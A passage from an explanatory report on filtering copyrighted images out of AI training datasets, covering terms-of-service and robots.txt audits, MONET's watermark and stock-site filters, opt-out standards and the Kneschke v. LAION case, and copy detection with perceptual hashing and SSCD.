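Blocking by website doesn't require recognising anything in the picture. Lee and colleagues took the 50 domains that supplied the most pictures, which together account for about 45% of the English samples they could download. Two people classified each domain's terms of service.

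Sites that forbid scraping supplied 60% of the pictures from these 50 domains: 57.1% came from sites whose terms forbid scraping without mentioning AI, and 3.2% from sites that forbid both scraping and AI use. About a third of the pictures came from sites that allow only personal, research or non-commercial use. A developer who respected the scraping bans on these domains would delete roughly 27% of all the English samples, many more than by searching for notices or watermarks, and would still have to read the terms of every smaller site.

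The dataset has only each image's address, which often identifies the company storing the image rather than the website whose terms apply. The address i.pinimg.com belongs to Pinterest, so Pinterest's terms apply to pictures there. But amazonaws.com is Amazon's storage service, where a museum and a picture agency may both keep their files, and Amazon's terms don't show what either of them allows. Delivery networks supplied 27.1% of the pictures from the top 50 domains, and website-hosting services another 18.6%. The team could not assign any type of licence to 46.9% of the pictures, mainly for this reason. A developer who either deletes or keeps everything on Amazon's servers will make the wrong choice for many of the pictures.

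Lee and colleagues recommend that future datasets include the address of the page where each image appeared. For existing datasets, a developer could probably recover many of these addresses for a few thousand dollars, because Common Crawl's metadata files record the page on which each image tag appeared. The developer would then have to interpret the terms of millions of sites, though a language model could do much of the reading.

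Even a correctly identified source website may not reflect the photographer's wishes, because strangers repost pictures. The audit sets this problem aside by assuming that whoever put a picture on a page respected the copyright, and it treats that person as the owner.

The team also checked the robots.txt files of the same 50 domains, many of which use large numbers of servers. They requested files from 96,436 servers and got usable ones from 81,273, covering about 1.13 million pictures. Few of the files disallowed all crawlers, but many disallowed those that collect data for AI.

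| Rule in the file | Pictures on sites that block the crawler completely | Share of the 1.13 million |
|---|---|---|
| For GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler | 538,431 | 48% |
| For CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler | 313,920 | 28% |
| For any crawler without its own rule | 18,595 | 1.7% |

A developer filtering by these files would therefore have to decide which crawler's rules to follow. The usual download tool doesn't identify itself as GPTBot or CCBot, so strictly only the general rule applies to it, and the developer could keep more than 98% of the pictures. But a site owner who has blocked OpenAI's crawler presumably doesn't want a developer the file doesn't name to train on the same pictures either.

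Since Common Crawl obeys these files, Lee and colleagues suspect that the owners blocked CCBot only after it had saved their pages. CommonPool still sends everyone who downloads it back to those sites. (Whether such a block is legally binding is a separate question, which belongs with opt-outs.)

### MONET: the filters in use

*MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset built using several of these filters together. Jasper Research, part of the AI company Jasper, started with 2.9 billion image-text pairs from public collections, mostly LAION-5B and COYO, a similar list of web pictures. The finished dataset, released in May 2026, has 103.8 million pairs, but little of that reduction came from filtering by ownership.

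| Step | Pairs removed | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|
| Public collections | – | 2.9 billion |
| Small or unattractive pictures and repeats removed, synthetic pictures added | about 2.8 billion | 121.1 million |
| Unsafe content | 2.5 million | 118.6 million |
| Further duplicates | 7.2 million | 111.5 million |
| Remaining small pictures | 1.9 million | 109.6 million |
| Blocked websites | 2.4 million | 107.2 million |
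| Watermarks | 3.4 million | 103.8 million |

Most of the reduction happened at the start, when the team dropped pictures under 512 by 512 pixels and those a program rated as unattractive. The two filters for signs of ownership removed 5.8 million pictures, about 5% of those that reached that stage.

The website filter deletes a picture if its web address contains the name of a known stock-photo provider. Dreamstime accounts for 1.45 million of the 2.42 million deletions, followed by Shutterstock with 225,000, Freepik with 176,000 and Getty with 175,000. The rule is crude but very easy to apply, and it catches pictures that a watermark detector can't. Aubin and colleagues noticed that most of the pictures from Unsplash and Pexels, and some from Getty, had no watermark.

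The rule also removes many free images and misses some that are sold under license. Unsplash and Pexels offer their pictures free of charge, even for commercial use, and the filter deleted about 270,000 of them. Pixabay is also on the list, so the filter would remove the CC0 photograph that Weinberg traced through four websites. A newspaper that licenses a Getty photograph normally puts it on its own server, at an address without Getty's name, so the filter keeps it.

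For watermarks, the team ran its own detector, with a hand-picked cut-off of 0.34, and a public one from LAION, and removed every picture that either detector flagged. This removed about 3% of the remaining pictures, whereas 9% to 13% of pictures in CommonPool have watermarks. The earlier steps may well have removed many watermarked pictures, since agencies' previews tend to be small and watermarks make pictures less attractive. The detectors may also have missed many. Aubin and colleagues show example pictures for different scores but don't report precision or recall, so the paper doesn't show which explanation matters more.

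The order of the steps also matters. The team removed near-duplicates before it looked for watermarks, keeping the copy with the best resolution and appearance from each group. Some near-duplicates differed only in a watermark. When a group contained an agency's preview and a clean copy of the same photograph, the team would usually keep the clean copy and discard the preview, whose watermark was the only evidence that somebody owned the photograph. The team could have used that evidence by running the watermark detector first and deleting the whole group whenever one copy had a watermark.

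The filters were fairly cheap to run. The whole project took about 175,000 hours of GPU time, 79% of which went into writing new captions. The stage that included the website and watermark filters took about 14%, or 24,500 hours, which is roughly 0.8 seconds per picture. At an assumed rental price of $2 to $3 an hour, that stage cost about $50,000 to $75,000. The same work on the 5.5 billion pictures in Re-LAION-5B would cost perhaps $3 million, compared with $230 million for people to look at each picture for ten seconds.

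Aubin and colleagues call the filters "not a representation of legal clearance" and leave it to users to check the terms that apply to them. They have good reason to be cautious. About 71 million of MONET's pictures, or 68%, come from LAION-5B, COYO and Conceptual 12M, which all took their pictures from the web. The permissive licence that the paper lists for LAION covers only the links, but MONET includes the picture files. MONET carries the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but Jasper can't license rights that belong to other people, and the paper describes the material as "web-sourced data we do not own".

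### What the training comparison shows

To test whether the filtering had improved the data, Jasper's team trained two copies of a model with 4 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), one on MONET and one on 103.8 million pairs drawn at random from the original 2.9 billion. The model trained on MONET did clearly better on GenEval, the CLIP score and a measure of visual appeal.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of deleting stock photographs and watermarked pictures, because the two datasets also differed in picture size, attractiveness, duplicates and captions, and about 13% of MONET consists of synthetic pictures from other image generators. Any of these differences could explain the gain, and new captions in particular have improved models in several other projects. The deletions themselves might have helped, done harm or had an effect too small to notice. The experiment also used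 the same number of pictures from each dataset, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on all 2.9 billion would have done better.

A developer can remove images from the main stock-photo sites and most images with visible watermarks and still get a competitive model. A separate, longer training run on MONET alone produced a model that scored 0.74 on GenEval, ahead of FLUX.1 [Dev] (0.66) and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large (0.71) but well behind Qwen-Image (0.87). The model was noticeably weak at writing text in pictures, which Aubin and colleagues attribute to a shortage of suitable examples.

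The synthetic pictures made up 75% of the training material at first and 30% later on. They came from FLUX.1, FLUX.2 and Z-Image, whose own training data is not public, so the pictures may have reintroduced some of what the filters kept out.

### How far better detectors could help

Watermark detection will probably improve. In *Wacky Misadventures in Detecting Watermarks*, the developer of JoyCaption, an image-captioning program, describes training a Google object-detection model to find watermarks, using about 2,000 examples. On 100 other pictures, half of them watermarked, it found 49 of the 50 watermarks and raised 4 false alarms.

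With those error rates, the results for 1,000 LAION pictures would be much better. The detector would catch 132 of the 135 watermarks and delete 69 clean pictures instead of 133. But the test used only a hundred pictures, and the detectors in the CommonPool audit also did well until they were tried on ordinary web pictures. This detector had similar weaknesses, and its false alarms included a coin with lettering and an arm patch with logos. The general models in the audit were fairly small, and today's best ones would presumably do better, at a higher price per picture.

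What counts as a watermark is also somewhat unclear. The JoyCaption developer included painters' signatures and social media handles. The developer then hired three freelancers to mark watermarks in a trial batch, and all three were less accurate than the developer's detector at the time. If people can't agree on what to mark, it is hard to train a detector or measure its accuracy.

JoyCaption's developer wanted to detect watermarks because people don't like them in generated pictures. The proposed remedies were to mention the watermark in the caption, so that the model learns to draw one only on request, or to ignore that part of the picture during training. Both keep the photographer's work in the dataset. A better watermark detector therefore makes it easier to respect the owner's claim, but also to train on the picture without getting unwanted watermarks in the output.

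Even with perfect detectors, deleting every picture with a watermark or a copyright notice would remove about 14% of the English pictures in CommonPool, if the two groups in the audit (11.1% and 2.55%) hardly overlap. Most of the remaining 86% would still be under copyright. Many would be unwatermarked copies of the deleted photographs, because customers who pay an agency get a file without the watermark and then publish it.

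Filtering for signs of ownership works reasonably well for narrower purposes, such as removing most of what one agency publishes on its own site, or respecting owners who have marked their work. But even perfect detection of these signs can't produce a dataset free of copyrighted works, because an unmarked picture isn't necessarily free to use. To get such a dataset, the developer would have to keep only pictures with a verifiable permission or a known public-domain status. Treating unmarked pictures as free would also penalise owners for what others do to their files. For example, a photographer who fills in the copyright field would lose its protection if a newspaper's server deleted the field when resizing the picture.

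## Removing works whose owners have opted out

A developer who can't tell which pictures are free to use could remove only the works whose owners have opted out. This avoids having to work out who made each of several billion pictures, because the owners who object come forward. The European Union's rule on text and data mining works this way. Under Article 4(3) of the 2019 copyright directive, owners who want to reserve their rights must do so "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means". The EU's AI Act of 2024 also requires providers of general-purpose AI models to identify these reservations and comply with them. Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION* puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

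The difficulty is that an owner usually has to refuse at a particular place on the web, and pictures don't stay in one place.

### Refusing for a website or for a picture

The robots.txt file covers one server, tags in a page's code cover that page, and terms of service cover whatever a site publishes. Most newer formats also apply to sites or pages. With the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep), a site can declare in a file that it reserves its text and data mining rights. Content Signals, which the content delivery network Cloudflare introduced in September 2025, adds a line to robots.txt that can allow search engines but refuse AI training. An owner can also opt out a single picture by writing the refusal into the image file or listing the picture in a registry.

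| Opt-out | Who can set it | Does it cover a copy on another site? |
|---|---|---|
| robots.txt, including Content Signals | Whoever runs the server | No |
| Tag in a page's code | Whoever controls the page | No |
| Terms of service | The site's operator | No |
| Registry of addresses | The owner, or a platform acting for owners | Only if somebody registers that address too |
| Tag inside the picture file | The photographer | Yes, until a website strips it out |

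Suppose Ana Ruiz decides that nobody may train on her picture of two boats. The blog's owner agrees to change its robots.txt, but the picture file is on a delivery network's server with its own robots.txt. A travel site has also copied the picture, and somebody has pinned it to Pinterest. Ruiz would have to find every copy and persuade each operator to act. Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026), in *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, conclude that owners can't opt out every copy of a work or opt out of every AI system. The British government heard a similar objection when it consulted on an opt-out rule, and has since shelved the proposal, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

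Owners can opt out by adding a tag to an image's metadata, but this works only if the tag stays in the file. Ippolito and Yu proposed a standard tag in *DONOTTRAIN*, and several metadata standards now offer one. But some sites, including X and Pinterest, strip this metadata, according to Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All*. Owners also have to tag each file and upload it again, so the method suits new images better than the billions already online. And a program has to download the file before it can read the tag.

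### What 3.4 million websites declare

Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, counted AI-training opt-outs on Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German websites. The survey covered every domain in those countries that Common Crawl recorded between July and September 2026, plus some extra Polish ones. A crawler visited them in October, and 3,445,751 responded. It collected each site's robots.txt, home page tags and a few other files that could contain an opt-out.

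Only 45,837 sites, or 1.3%, had an opt-out. The rate was 0.70% in Germany, 2.08% in Poland, 2.94% in Slovakia and 3.82% in the Czech Republic. In every country, more than 93% of the opt-outs relied mainly on crawler rules in robots.txt or on Content Signals. TDMRep, a protocol designed specifically for reserving text and data mining rights, was the main signal for at most 1.7%.

Many site owners never edit their robots.txt, because the company that runs their shop or blog software generates it. Lawenda also compared the files behind these opt-outs with the companies' templates and found that platform and hosting defaults had produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs, 71% of the Slovak ones and 15% to 20% of those in the other three countries.

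| Platform | How the setting works | Sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish online shops) | On unless the merchant changes it | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (Czech online shops) | On unless the merchant changes it | 60.3% |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Off until the customer switches it on | 0.3% to 2.1% |
| Squarespace | Off until the owner switches it on | 0.2% |

Shoptet's default settings allow search and refuse AI training. Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops and found that the opt-out appeared on 23 of them between August and September 2026, which suggests that one software update added it everywhere. Without Shoptet's template, the Czech rate would be 0.84%.

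These figures make it hard to treat the lack of an opt-out as consent. Czech shopkeepers' sites opt out hundreds of times as often as sites built with Squarespace, but the owners' views on AI training probably don't differ that much. Most people seem to keep the default setting, so whether a site opts out may reflect its software more than its owner's wishes. The law is also unsettled on whether a platform's default counts as the owner's decision.

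The survey also doesn't show that owners who haven't opted out object, because Lawenda didn't ask them. Some may want AI assistants to recommend their shop. Popular sites opt out 3.6 to 13 times as often as the rest, and 31% of the 131 German sites in the top 10,000 of a worldwide popularity list do so. Their owners may have staff to handle opt-outs, or they may have more to lose.

Popular sites also tend to hold more pictures, so the share of pictures affected by opt-outs may be much higher than the share of sites that opt out. For example, among CommonPool's 50 largest sources, sites that block OpenAI's crawler supplied nearly half of the pictures checked.

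The true rates are probably higher than the survey's, because a site that blocks Common Crawl's crawler rarely gets into a list drawn from Common Crawl. To measure this gap, Lawenda took a random sample of 10,000 domains from the Slovak registry's public list of all 493,505. Of the domains that responded, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list. The Common Crawl list had missed about a third of the opt-outs. Some delivery networks also block AI crawlers in ways that don't show up in the files Lawenda collected.

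A developer who builds a new dataset from a recent Common Crawl snapshot automatically leaves out the pages of sites that block the crawler. LAION-5B and CommonPool are too old to have this advantage.

### Spawning's Do Not Train Registry

A registry lets owners opt out without help from whoever runs the server that hosts their work. Spawning, the company behind Source.Plus, set one up alongside Have I Been Trained, a search engine for the images in LAION-5B. Artists could search for their own work there and opt it out.

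By March 2023 Spawning had collected about 80 million opt-outs, and Stability AI had promised to respect them when it trained Stable Diffusion 3. Individual artists had opted out very few of these pictures themselves, despite The Decoder's headline, *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data*. Open Future's *Spawning.ai announces to have collected opt-out requests for 80 million artworks* (2023) reports that just over 40,000, about one in 2,000, came through the search engine. The rest came from platforms such as ArtStation, where artists show their portfolios, and from large owners such as Shutterstock.

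The 80 million opted-out works made up about 1.4% of LAION-5B. Open Future's report came out about a year before Stable Diffusion 3, so it can confirm only that Stability AI made the promise, not what the company eventually left out.

*Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024), a paper by Spawning's own staff, reports that the registry covered about 2 billion addresses by October 2024. Owners can register a whole domain at once, which probably explains much of the growth. The paper also cites a Hugging Face analysis, which found that the registry included 25.4% of the links in Conceptual Captions 3M, an older dataset of 3.3 million captioned web pictures.

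That is far more than 1.4%, but the two figures aren't comparable, because the registry had grown about 25-fold and a few agencies that opted out in bulk may have supplied many of the older dataset's pictures. Because of those bulk opt-outs, the 25.4% also doesn't mean that a quarter of the photographers objected.

The registry has some of the weaknesses of robots.txt because it works with addresses. If Ruiz registered the address of the file on the delivery network, a developer who checked the travel site's copy would find no opt-out unless somebody had registered that address too. Recognising the copy would require comparing the pictures themselves.

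A registry also needs someone to maintain it and developers to consult it. The project profile *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, on datalicenses.pages.dev, lists no updates after September 2025, so it is unclear whether the registry still operates. Spawning also proposed a file called ai.txt, but IPTC's */ai.txt* lists only 4 of 502 news publishers with one.

Developers may also not know about opt-out requests sent to the organisation that supplies their data. Common Crawl (2025) published the legal opt-out requests it had received from publishers because many users of its archive didn't know about them. It has since marked that announcement as obsolete.

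Spawning's *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION* argues that developers should check for opt-outs when they train a model, because the images may have been crawled years earlier and owners change their minds. Spawning has an interest in this argument because it offers a tool for such checks, but it is right about the timing. A check at crawl time would have missed every owner of images in CommonPool who first opted out in 2023 or later.

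### LAION's replies to photographers

In early 2023, Robert Kneschke, a stock photographer in Berlin, used Have I Been Trained to find many of his pictures in LAION's data, and he asked LAION to remove them. According to PetaPixel's *Court Rules Against Photographer Who Sued AI Dataset for Copyright Theft* (2024), LAION answered that it only kept a database of links to public files. Basic Tutorials, a technology site, reports that Kneschke also received a bill of around €900 for processing the request.

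LAION still gives owners much the same answer. It says in its FAQ that "there is nothing to remove" and that the research exception covers its work anyway. It advises owners who want a picture removed from the web to contact the site that hosts it.

LAION treats people who appear in a picture differently from those who own the copyright. Under the EU's data protection law, they can fill in a form, and if LAION can verify the request, it deletes the entry from its own data and from future releases. If a sailor had been standing in one of Ruiz's boats, for example, the sailor could have the entry removed, although Ruiz could not. LAION can't recall older releases that other people are still sharing, but it can delete an entry from its own data when it thinks the law requires it.

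### Kneschke v. LAION

Kneschke then sued LAION in Germany over one photograph, which LAION had downloaded from the agency's website in 2021 to check whether the image matched its description. The case concerns only that download, not the training of any image generator. The agency's terms prohibited automated programs from downloading its content, and the site's source code contained the same ban, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*.

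LAION could rely on either of the EU's two text and data mining exceptions, which German law implements in section 60d (for research) and section 44b (for everyone). Only section 44b allows owners to opt out, and opt-outs for online works must be machine-readable.

The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under the research exception, but the judges spent almost half the judgment on section 44b. They thought the agency's ban would probably have been a valid opt-out, and that Kneschke could rely on it because only the agency could put a ban on its own site. The ban was in ordinary prose, which most lawyers didn't regard as machine-readable. The judges replied that if companies are free to build ever better language models, they should also have to use such technology to read a website's terms.

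The Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 but took a different view of the opt-out. Open Future's *LAION Round 2* (2025), by Paul Keller, explains that the court required a program to be able to interpret the text well enough to skip the reserved works automatically, not just capture it. The agency's ban never mentioned data mining, so a program would have had to work out that the ban covered it.

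The judges also assessed this by the technology of the second half of 2021, when LAION made the copy and capable language models were not yet widely available. They found that the ban didn't count as an opt-out, so both exceptions protected LAION.

The finding on section 44b matters most to companies, but it may not help them much today. Keller doubts that a court would decide the same way about a copy made in 2025. This is a particular problem for users of LAION's list, because each of them downloads the pictures again. If the date of the copy decides the question, a company that downloads Kneschke's photograph in late 2026 can't rely on the fact that software couldn't read the opt-out in 2021.

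Kneschke appealed again, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. *Datensatz für KI-Training*, a news agency report carried by Unternehmen-Heute, describes the hearing. The presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was a copy and said the question was whether an exception justified it. Kneschke's lawyer argued that LAION hadn't mined data, because mining means analysing large amounts of it and LAION had compared one picture with one text at a time. LAION's lawyer called this a textbook example of data mining. LAION's argument seems stronger, since LAION made the same comparison for about 50 billion pairs.

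Koch also said that the court would have to refer any open questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. The German court is due to announce its decision on 17 December 2026, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), and that decision may be a referral. The EU court is already considering a Hungarian case about Google's Gemini. Its Advocate General, whose advice to the judges isn't binding, considers AI training mostly permissible, dasTECHNO's *EuGH-Generalanwalt* (2026) reports.

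### Which refusals a developer has to read

For now, what counts as a valid opt-out depends partly on the country. Lawenda cites an Amsterdam court that rejected a robots.txt file in 2024 because it excluded only certain AI crawlers, and a Budapest court that accepted robots.txt as an objection to indexing by a search engine. According to Open Future, a Danish court held in October 2025 that a ban stated on an ordinary web page could be enough. None of these cases was about AI training. Poland's statute requires a machine-readable format with metadata, while Slovakia's sets no particular form.

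If other courts followed the Amsterdam court, many existing opt-outs might fail. Depending on the country, 20% to 42% of the sites in Lawenda's survey that opt out with crawler rules name only one company's crawlers. Other developers could argue that the owners of these sites never refused them.

Whether general scraping bans like the one in Kneschke's case count as opt-outs may affect even more pictures. Lawenda estimates that fewer than 0.1% of sites have terms that explicitly refuse data mining or AI training. A developer who counts only those refusals would keep the pictures from sites that forbid scraping without mentioning AI. Such sites supplied more than half of the pictures from CommonPool's 50 largest sources.

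A common format would remove much of this uncertainty, but there is little sign of one. The European Commission ran a consultation from December 2025 to January 2026 on which formats developers should have to recognise, but had not published a list by October. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on the vocabulary for opt-outs. Keller, an editor of the group's draft, reported in December 2025 that it defined only two terms and that members were not close to agreeing on either.

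Cloudflare and a group of mainly American publishers have also introduced formats, each with its own categories. A developer who wants to respect every refusal has to support every format.

### How Apertus 1.5 applies opt-outs

Apertus is a family of open language models from Swiss public institutions. The October 2026 version, Apertus 1.5, can interpret images but not generate them. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project handles opt-outs in data that other people collected, often years earlier.

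If a record includes the address of the page where the picture appeared, the team checks that address against a list of sites that refuse AI use in their robots.txt files. When a site opts out this year, the team also drops its pages that a crawler saved in previous years. This method works for MINT-1T, a large collection of web documents with pictures, because its web-page records keep the page address.

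Many datasets list only each image's address or the name of another dataset. For these, the team records that opt-out filtering is "not technically available". It could have checked the server that hosts each picture, but it didn't want to treat a hosting service as the owner. The team apparently uses these datasets anyway. Ruiz's row in LAION-5B would be in this group, so her picture would stay in even if the blog refused AI training in its robots.txt. To be sure of respecting such refusals, the team would have to leave out every dataset without page addresses.

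The MINT-1T pictures also show how much a developer may be assuming when it relies on opt-outs. Removing the sites on the exclusion list discards about 2% of the pictures. The team also considered keeping only sites that appear in its database of robots.txt files, which would have discarded about 96%. So the team seems to have no robots.txt on record for more than 90% of the pictures, and it treats the lack of a record like permission.

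Some of those sites probably refuse. The team could check by requesting the missing files, as Lee and colleagues did for CommonPool's largest sources.

### The case for asking first

Under an opt-in rule, a developer could use a work only if its owner had agreed. Hutiri and colleagues point out that an opt-out rule includes everyone by default. Owners are responsible for objecting, though they may not know that a dataset contains their pictures, and developers control whether the refusals have any effect. An objection also comes too late once a model has learned from the picture. Copyright normally requires permission before a work is used. Hutiri and colleagues work for Sony AI, whose parent company owns large music and film catalogues, but their argument applies at least as much to someone like Ruiz, who has no legal department.

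They also want to let owners set conditions instead of only saying yes or no. An owner could, for example, allow personal use of generated pictures but not advertising. They propose a system that would check each user's request against these conditions before the model produces anything. This would give owners more control over the output, but a developer would still need to know which pictures it may train on.

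The main argument for opt-out is that it is more workable than asking permission. A developer can check a list of refusals automatically, whereas asking permission means finding the owners of billions of undocumented pictures. Many owners could never be found, and others wouldn't answer.

Lawenda's figures support this. If at most 2% of site owners switch on a refusal, there is little reason to expect many more to switch on a permission. An opt-in dataset would therefore leave out many pictures whose owners wouldn't have minded. Opt-out is easier for the developer largely because it doesn't require an answer from most owners, but many owners who do mind never opt out, so their pictures stay in the dataset.

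These errors also affect different people. Under opt-in, the developer goes without some pictures it could have used, while under opt-out, owners who never heard about the choice lose control of their work. Defenders of opt-out therefore have to show that the extra pictures are worth this loss of control, not only that the dataset is larger.

Website companies could reduce the guesswork by asking people directly. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked customers who add a new domain whether to block AI crawlers. A photo-sharing site could ask photographers the same question when they upload a picture, and publish the answer with it. Developers would then have an explicit answer for many new pictures. However, someone who reposts another person's work could give the wrong answer, and the pictures already in LAION-5B would have no answer.

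## Finding every copy and withdrawing works already distributed

Suppose Ana Ruiz asks a developer to remove her photograph of two boats, and the developer agrees. Ownership is no longer a problem, because Ruiz supplied the picture herself. But the dataset may also include the copies on the travel site and on Pinterest, each with its own row and address, and the developer has to find them all. It must also consider everyone who has already downloaded the dataset or trained a model on it.

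### How a program recognises a copy

The easiest way to search for a picture is to look up its address in the table. This requires no downloading, but it misses every copy stored at another address. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) examined the 25 most repeated addresses in LAION-2B-en, the English part of LAION-5B, and found that some of them led to the same image.

Comparing file hashes finds identical copies of an image at any web address, but it misses copies that a website has resized or recompressed, because changing any part of a file changes its hash.

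Perceptual hashing gets around this by describing roughly what the picture looks like. Aubin and colleagues used a common version, pHash, to remove repeats from MONET. The program converts the picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 32 by 32 pixels and breaks it down into coarse and fine patterns of light and dark. It keeps the 64 coarsest patterns and uses one bit for each to record whether it is stronger or weaker than the median. The distance between two pictures is the number of bits that differ.

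Pictures 2 bits apart were usually copies that looked the same. But the method discards so much detail that it also matches different pictures with similar layouts. One group of false matches, only 1 bit apart, showed a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each on a plain background. Flipping or cropping a picture moves its light and dark areas, so a real copy can end up as far from the original as an unrelated picture.

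The most capable of these methods uses a neural network trained to recognise copies. *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's SSCD, which turns each picture into a list of 512 numbers. During training, a program makes two altered versions of every picture, for example by cropping, flipping, blurring or recolouring it, or adding text or an emoji. The network learns to produce similar lists for the two versions and dissimilar lists for different pictures. An extra term in the training objective, −log(distance to the nearest different picture), pushes the lists for unrelated pictures further apart, so that a single cut-off for identifying copies can work across all pictures.

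Pizzi and colleagues tested SSCD on a benchmark with 50,000 query pictures, 10,000 of which were altered copies of images in a collection of a million. The score averages precision over all levels of recall, and 100 would mean finding every copy without a false match. SSCD scored 61.5, or 75.3 with a larger network and an extra correction, while a general-purpose model scored 13.1. The benchmark includes heavy manual edits, so ordinary web copies are presumably easier to find.

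| Method | Copies it finds | Copies it misses | Typical false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Rows with the same link | Copies at any other address | A new picture at the old address |
| File hash | Identical files | Resized or recompressed files | Almost none |
| Perceptual hash | Resized or recompressed files | Flipped, cropped or recoloured copies | Pictures with a similar layout |
| SSCD | Most flipped, cropped, recoloured or watermarked copies | Small parts of a collage | Charts from one template, photographs of one landmark |

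For MONET, matching addresses and perceptual hashes removed about 21.6 million pictures, and SSCD then found another 5.2 million that had got past both.

### What a threshold of 0.75 trades off

SSCD compares two pictures by the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, so identical pictures score 1. The developer must choose the minimum score that counts as a copy. Aubin and colleagues used 0.75, which SSCD's developers recommend because it gave 90% precision on the benchmark. Precision doesn't measure how many copies scored below 0.75.

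The MONET team also looked at random pairs in narrow bands of scores. Above 0.75 they consistently saw near-duplicates, and below it they saw related but different pictures, such as separate frames from one series. But two bar charts with the same design and completely different data scored 0.92, and two quotations printed beside the same portrait scored 0.91. A stricter threshold of 0.9 would still have deleted one picture from each pair.

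A lower threshold would catch more of the heavily edited copies of Ruiz's photograph, but also more of other people's photographs of boats in fog. It might also catch other frames Ruiz took that morning, which she probably wants removed too. The program can't distinguish those frames from a stranger's photographs, because it compares only the images and has no information about who took them.

The right threshold depends on why the developer is looking for copies. If the aim is only to reduce repeats, missing some is acceptable, so a threshold chosen for precision makes sense. For a removal request, a missed copy leaves the work in the dataset. The developer could set a lower threshold and have a person or a second program check the matches. Pizzi and colleagues say that precise matching often needs such a check anyway. A dataset of billions of pictures also creates far more chances for a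 false match than the benchmark's one million.

Adam Eisgrau was therefore right to warn during the AB 412 debate about false matches, but for one owner's pictures the matches should be few enough to check. Finding copies of a picture that someone has supplied is probably the most practical part of the task.

### How much of LAION repeats itself

*On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (Webster, Simon and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known estimate of repetition in LAION. It found that roughly 700 million of the pictures in the English part, about a third, are duplicates. Each distinct picture therefore takes up about 1.4 rows of the dataset on average, but one appeared more than 5,000 times.

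Webster and colleagues searched for copies without downloading the pictures. They compressed the CLIP embeddings that LAION had already published and looked for very close neighbours. The search took several days on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory, so computing power isn't a serious obstacle.

The number of duplicates is approximate. Depending on the settings, the searches found between 625 and 682 million, with a precision of 91% or 92%. The team measured precision against the uncompressed embeddings, using a cut-off they had checked by eye. At 91%, about 60 million of the 682 million would be false matches. The team also expected the method to miss some duplicates. CLIP is less suited than SSCD to telling a copy from a similar picture, because it was trained to match pictures with texts.

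Many of the repeats have little to do with artists. *What's In My Big Data?* reports that the second most common web address in LAION-2B-en, with 27,162 rows, leads to an all-white image from a website for computer drivers. But people also repost popular artworks and film stills, so an owner who lists only the addresses they know about can easily leave most copies in place. Repetition also makes a model more likely to memorise the picture.

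### Fan art, merchandise and photographs of sculptures

Pizzi and colleagues count two pictures as copies only if they come from the same two-dimensional source. By that definition, a fan's drawing of Mario and a photograph of a Mario lunchbox aren't copies of anything Nintendo has published, and two visitors' photographs of the same sculpture aren't copies of each other. All of these pictures can still show a protected work, because copyright can cover a character's design or a sculpture as well as a particular image of it.

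Copy detection finds few of these pictures, and a model can learn from them what the character looks like. In *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, He, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out that characters behave like general concepts, appearing in many poses, sizes and variations. They tested 50 characters on several image generators. One open model, Playground v2.5, produced about 60% of the characters when the prompt included the character's name, and about 48% when it gave a description of around 60 words without the name. The words "videogame, plumber" were enough to produce Mario.

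The team also looked for the words most likely to make a model generate a character by accident. The best predictor was how often a word appeared with the character's name in LAION's captions. This doesn't show whether the models learned Mario from Nintendo's pictures or from other people's. But if a developer deleted every official image and its copies, any fan art and photos of costumes and toys would remain, many of them with "Mario" in the caption.

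Finding these pictures means searching by subject. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) did something similar in *Opt-In Art* when they built a training set without paintings or drawings. They started with about 11 million photographs, dropped those with art-related words in the caption, and then used CLIP to drop those that looked like art. They checked 10,000 pictures by hand before and after the filtering to see how well it worked.

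| Found in 10,000 pictures | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 36 | 0 |
| Stamps | 71 | 0 |
| Sculptures | 120 | 29 |
| Logos | 36 | 12 |
| All artworks | 315 | 71 |

The filter deleted about a fifth of the dataset to remove artworks that appeared in about 3% of it, so roughly seven out of eight deleted pictures contained no art. That was acceptable for an experiment that could spare the photographs. Removing one sculptor's work from LAION-5B would be harder, because the program would have to recognise particular sculptures from any angle.

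Even a perfect search would leave legal questions, since a parody may be lawful and some countries let anyone photograph sculptures in public places. The developer would still have to judge the pictures one at a time or delete all of them.

### The Re-LAION-5B revision

The most thorough removal from a large open image dataset involved child sexual abuse images rather than copyrighted works. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B contained links to such images. Outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. LAION (2023) announced on 19 December that it was temporarily withdrawing its datasets and asked everyone with a copy to delete it or remove the suspected links.

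The 2,236 links that LAION eventually removed matched hashes on outside lists. In its account of the revision, LAION breaks them down by source:

| Source of the list | Hashes supplied | Matches in LAION-5B |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 14 million | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation (UK) | 2.2 million | 18 |
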